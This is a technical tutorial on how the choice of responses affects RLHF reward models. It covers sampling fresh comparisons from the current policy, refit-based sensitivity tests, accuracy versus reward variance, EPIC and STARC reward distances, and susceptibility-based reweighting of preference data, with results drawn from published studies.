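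Staying close to the reference policy helps only if that policy resembles the models that wrote the compared responses. If it doesn't, a team should calculate coverage against those models, or first collect comparisons of responses from its own reference policy.

### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

The main remedy is to sample new pairs from the current policy, label them and train again. Kim and colleagues explain that this works better than collecting the same number of pairs at the start because each update brings the policy closer to the target. Its next responses then cover the target better, and the next batch of labels is more informative.

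For a simplified class of policies with Bradley–Terry preferences, the number of comparisons needed to estimate the target policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$ depends on how they are collected. Ignoring constants and minor factors, a fixed dataset from the starting policy needs $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $C$ is the worst feature-based coverage coefficient within a distance $R$ of the target. Training in rounds needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the fixed dataset needs a million comparisons and training in rounds needs about 40,000. The first batch must still contain about $C$ comparisons, because the starting policy has to produce some informative responses before coverage can improve.

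Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from a separate reward model. Before training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0%. Three passes of DPO through one batch of its responses raised this to 41.3%. Training on a fresh batch in each of three rounds raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. On summarization, averaged over five runs, fresh batches kept improving the policy, while further training on the first batch stopped helping and then made it worse. Fresh responses helped, but the three rounds also used about three times as many labels, so a fairer test would give the fixed dataset the same number of labels.

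Collecting new comparisons from people is expensive. Three rounds would cost about $1.5 million at the price Lambert gives for a small contract, and would take at least 18 weeks. An automatic labeler is much cheaper, but Kim and colleagues point out that the policy then converges to the labeler's preferences. If the labeler is a fixed reward model, it has the same coverage problem on the new responses. A reasonable compromise is to label most new pairs automatically and pay people to check the kinds of response that have become much more common since the last human labels.

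A more fundamental objection is that the policy determines which responses the reward model is tested on. If the reward model underrates a good kind of response and the policy stops producing it, later batches won't include any. The reward model can then be accurate on the current policy's responses without ever correcting the mistake.

Fresh data can also change the goal partway through training. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a reward model fitted to equally sampled responses ranks A first. A policy trained on that reward model, with an equal-probability reference policy and $\beta = 0.5$, gives A 61% of the time, B 34% and C 5%. A new reward model fitted to comparisons from this policy ranks B first, because C's share is now below 1/7. Kim and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes Bradley–Terry.

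Drawing part of each batch from a source that doesn't depend on the policy reduces both problems. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen in advance to make the reward estimates precise in every direction of the feature space. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the amount of data needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Their experiments didn't test this sampler, and finding the fixed distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

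A team can approximate it by reserving a share of each batch for responses from earlier checkpoints, other models and prompts that ask for varied answers. Half is a sensible starting point when raters disagree strongly or the policy's responses have become uniform, and a smaller share is enough when the responses are still varied. The team should choose this share before training and keep it fixed across rounds, so that changes in the reward model's ranking are easier to trace to the policy's own responses.

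## Measuring sensitivity to the response distribution

A team can measure how much its choice of responses affects its reward model by changing the responses and refitting the model. The results are informative only if the team keeps everything else the same and knows how much two fits differ by chance.

### A test in five steps

1. Fit the same reward model on two candidate distributions, such as the current policy's responses and a mix from other models. Use the same prompts, number of comparisons, pairing rule and source of labels for both.
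2. Compare how the two fits rank responses, first on a fixed set with responses from several models, then on samples from the policies trained with each fit.
3. Add near-duplicates of one kind of response and refit.
4. Return to the original data, change the weights on the comparisons and refit.
5. Repeat every fit with new random seeds and newly sampled comparisons.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) carried out much of the first two steps in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using five candidate distributions. They started with UltraFeedback response pairs, which other models had written, and replaced some or all of them with pairs written by their starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. One existing reward model labeled all the pairs.

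| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Replacing the last quarter of the UltraFeedback pairs gained 0.4 points on the policy's responses but lost 10.2 points on the others. This supports reserving part of each batch for other sources. However, a single reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment can't show what happens when raters disagree. Testing that would require human labels for at least a subset.

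The third step needs a control, because extra comparisons change a fit even if they contain no duplicates. The team should also fit a model with the same number of extra comparisons drawn from the original distribution. The order of the rewards changed in the Paris study, but the gaps between rewards can change even when the order doesn't, so the team should check both. In the example with responses A, B and C, doubling the copies of A lowers C's share from 1/3 to 1/4. A stays first, but its lead over B in weighted win rate falls from 0.067 to 0.038.

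For the fourth step, the team can use likelihood ratios as weights or double the weight of one generator's responses. As a control, the team can shuffle the same weights at random among the comparisons, which keeps the effective sample size the same without favoring any kind of response.

The repeats show how much of the disagreement is noise. For one test pair, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the fractions of runs that rank the first response higher under the two candidate distributions. Two runs on different distributions disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Two runs on the same distribution disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ or $2p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the first leaves

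$$(p_1-p_2)^2$$

If runs on different distributions disagree about 14% of test pairs and runs on the same distribution disagree about 11%, the excess is 0.03. The square root of this is about 0.17, so changing the distribution typically shifts the chance that a run ranks one response above the other by about 17 percentage points. A team that trained only one model per distribution would see only the 14%, most of which is due to variation between runs.

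The noise can also differ between conditions. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training data, the standard deviation across seeds on one set of test pairs rose from 0.3 to 3.0 points.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The fits differ no more than repeated runs do | The choice between these two distributions has little effect on the tested responses |
| The fits differ, but less as both datasets grow | Limited data |
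| The fits still differ with plenty of data, on pairs common in both datasets | Misspecification |
| The fits agree on the fixed set but not on the policy's samples | Poor coverage |
| Duplicates change the order of other responses | The ranking depends on how often responses appear |
| Changing the generator matters, but changing the weights doesn't | The model fits nearly every label, or the old data lack the relevant responses |

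The third row follows from the earlier result of Pukdee and colleagues, because how often each pair appears changes the best fit only when no perfect fit exists.

Five repeats each for two generators, one set of duplicates and one set of weights make 20 fits, plus the controls. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours for one pass through their data with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so 20 such fits would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. A first check with a smaller model can use much less compute.

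### Accuracy depends on the test pairs

A reward model's accuracy depends on the distribution of response pairs used to measure it. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the model correctly ranks a pair drawn from a given distribution. In the A, B, C example, the reward model fitted with equal sampling ranks A above B, although 55% of raters prefer B, and ranks the other two pairs correctly. Its accuracy in predicting the majority's choice is therefore 67% if the three pairs are equally common, 31% if the generator produces A, B and C 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and zero if a policy produces only A and B.

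Testing on held-out data from the training source can hide important differences between reward models. In tests by Lin and colleagues, ordinary reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards in 52% of experiments on such data and 95% of experiments on other datasets. To isolate the effect of changing the responses, they also kept the UltraFeedback test prompts but had Llama 3 models write new responses, which GPT-4 labeled by the original procedure. The implicit reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on these responses too. Teams can use the same design to test a reward model on a new policy's responses.

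### What benchmark scores predict

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how well it picks the best of several responses. They used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best response to each prompt. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

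They then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before training, its average score on nine tests was 54.1. The table shows five of the results.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
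| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. Both starting points descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so the later training has to match too, not just the pretrained model. The third row shows a smaller loss when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

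Low benchmark scores still predicted worse results. The three reward models that scored below 45 gave the policy final scores of 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4. Among reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.7 all gave it final scores between 59.5 and 60.7. *RewardBench 2* is therefore better for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among good ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the original RewardBench predicted RLHF results even less reliably, since its scores correlated negatively with those results among top models.

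Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. It may matter because PPO can move the policy much further than best-of-16 selection, which changes the distribution by at most about 1.8 nats. Reward models also tend to favor responses from their own model family. On 977 prompts answered by eight models, they ranked these responses higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A sensitivity test should therefore keep the reward model's starting point constant and include responses from several families in the fixed set. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

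### Reward variance

Accuracy ignores the size of reward gaps, but policy training depends on it. Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by the variance of the reward over the policy's responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The rewards from the same reward model can have high variance under one policy and low variance under another. In the A, B, C example, the rewards fitted with equal sampling are 1.25, 0.96 and 0. Their variance is 0.29 under a policy that gives all three responses equally often, but only 0.02 under one that splits its responses between A and B. The second policy gets a much weaker training signal from the same rewards.

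Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy is likely to write.

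In one test, shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing its order produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. This model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

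This variance depends on the choice of responses. In the experiment with five candidate distributions, it rose from 0.31 when none of the responses came from the policy to 0.63 when all of them did. After one pass of training, the variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to have low variance, so they are more useful as evidence for the theory than as a formula for choosing a model.

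High variance doesn't help if the reward model ranks responses wrongly. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but its inaccuracy kept the true reward from rising as much. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy. A team should therefore report both accuracy and variance on its own policy's responses. It should first put the rewards on a common scale, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

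### Distances between reward functions

A team can also compare two reward functions directly, without labels or policy training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC for agents that move between states. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a stated coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

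$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are exactly opposed. For a reward model that scores whole responses, the first step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward.

The distance between two reward models can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. The A, B, C example produced two reward models, one fitted with equal sampling and the other with 45/45/10 sampling. Both score C far below the others, but they disagree about A and B. The distance between them is 0.14 if the coverage distribution weights the three responses equally, 0.56 if C has a weight of 1%, and 1 if C is absent. A reported distance therefore means little without the coverage distribution used to compute it.

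Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward function. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio of how often the optimal policies visit a transition (a move from one state to another) to how often the coverage distribution includes it. This is the same kind of ratio as the coverage coefficients in the previous section.

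In a maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the distances from learned rewards to the true reward varied by less than a factor of two across three coverage distributions, and the ranking of the rewards stayed the same. But they also built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's behavior and 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random behavior. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. For language models, the coverage distribution should likewise mix the current policy's responses with plausible responses from other sources, and the distance on each source is worth reporting separately.

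Later papers describe two problems with EPIC's first step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) says that computing it exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Averaging over sampled responses to a prompt largely avoids both problems if the samples are realistic.

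*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and Gleave, 2023) proposes a family of distances that give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Because of the lower bound, a large distance guarantees that optimizing the wrong reward can lead to high regret. A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee this. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to calculate one of the STARC distances. After a step like EPIC's first, the calculation divides each reward function by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values), then takes half the distance between the results.

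This version doesn't require a coverage distribution, but its norm weights every entry equally. In the A, B, C example, it gives 0.14, the same as EPIC with equal weights. Over all possible strings, it would mostly measure how two reward models score gibberish, so a team comparing language reward models still has to choose a weighting.

### Estimating the effect of every comparison

Refitting can test only a few changes to the data. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each training pair with its susceptibility, the derivative of a model's behavior with respect to the data distribution.

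They start from a trained reward model and sample many slightly different versions of it, favoring those with low training loss. Let $\phi$ be a behavior of interest, such as the loss on a set of test pairs. Moving a small fraction $h$ of the training weight onto pair $z$ multiplies each version's probability by $e^{-ch(\ell_z-L)}$, where $\ell_z$ is its loss on that pair, $L$ is its average training loss and $c$ is a constant. Versions that do well on the pair become more probable, so the average of $\phi$ moves toward their values. Differentiating at $h=0$ and dividing by $c$ gives

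$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z-L\big]$$

For example, suppose there are two equally likely versions. One has a test loss of 0.9, and its loss on the pair is 0.1 above its average loss. The other has a test loss of 0.7, and its loss on the pair is 0.1 below its average. The covariance is 0.01 and the susceptibility is −0.01, so giving the pair more weight lowers the test loss.

Averaging the susceptibilities of all pairs from one source estimates the effect of adding more data from it. Wang and colleagues measured losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in a short, a detailed and a Markdown-formatted version. The better answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, the worse answer is in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. More data from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias, would raise the loss on Easy chat comparisons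 and lower it on Hard ones. More data from Magpie Ultra, where an instruction-tuned model wrote the winners and a base model wrote the losers, would lower both losses, but the Easy loss more. With the susceptibilities, a team can estimate the effect of many such changes without refitting for each one, but calculating them takes far more compute than a single refit.

The calculation also works in reverse, which Wang and colleagues call patterning. They chose a target change $d$ of +2, −1 and −2 for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. Three targets can't determine the weights of 74,508 pairs, so they took the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes. If $\chi_j$ lists the three susceptibilities of pair $j$, its weight is

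$$w_j = 1+\alpha\,\chi_j^{\top}\Big(\sum_i \chi_i\chi_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1} d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Pairs whose effects match the target gain weight, and pairs that work against it lose weight. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the winner and loser, so the method also reversed some recorded preferences.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after retraining Gemma 2 9B with these weights and with two variants. Each result is an average over five seeds.

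| Test | Three targets | Three targets, 2,112 weights reset | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | +14.2 | +14.6 | +10.2 |
| RM-Bench Normal | −1.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| RM-Bench Easy | −14.0 | −10.9 | −5.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | −0.4 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Easy, harmless requests that look dangerous | −44.1 | −13.3 | −1.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

The largest side effect was that the reward model became much more likely to prefer refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced this to 2,112 pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer answer. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining removed about two thirds of the side effect without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons,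 which is strong evidence that these pairs caused much of the problem. Using separate targets for five kinds of prompt (fifteen targets in all) also avoided most of the side effect, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

The weights did more than penalize length. In a single run, weights based only on length raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 41 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.

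Weights calculated on Gemma 2 9B also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on the 2B model and 13.6 points on the 27B model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A team could therefore calculate the weights once for a model family, rather than repeat the susceptibility estimates, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours, for each size. The weights may not carry over to another family.

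A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but these changes were large, so the theory gave only a direction, and retraining was needed to show whether it helped. Wang and colleagues took the target from RM-Bench and also tested on it, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets and $\alpha$, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check. A team that uses susceptibilities on its own data should choose the target from one set of comparisons and keep another for the final check, preferably one with its own policy's responses.
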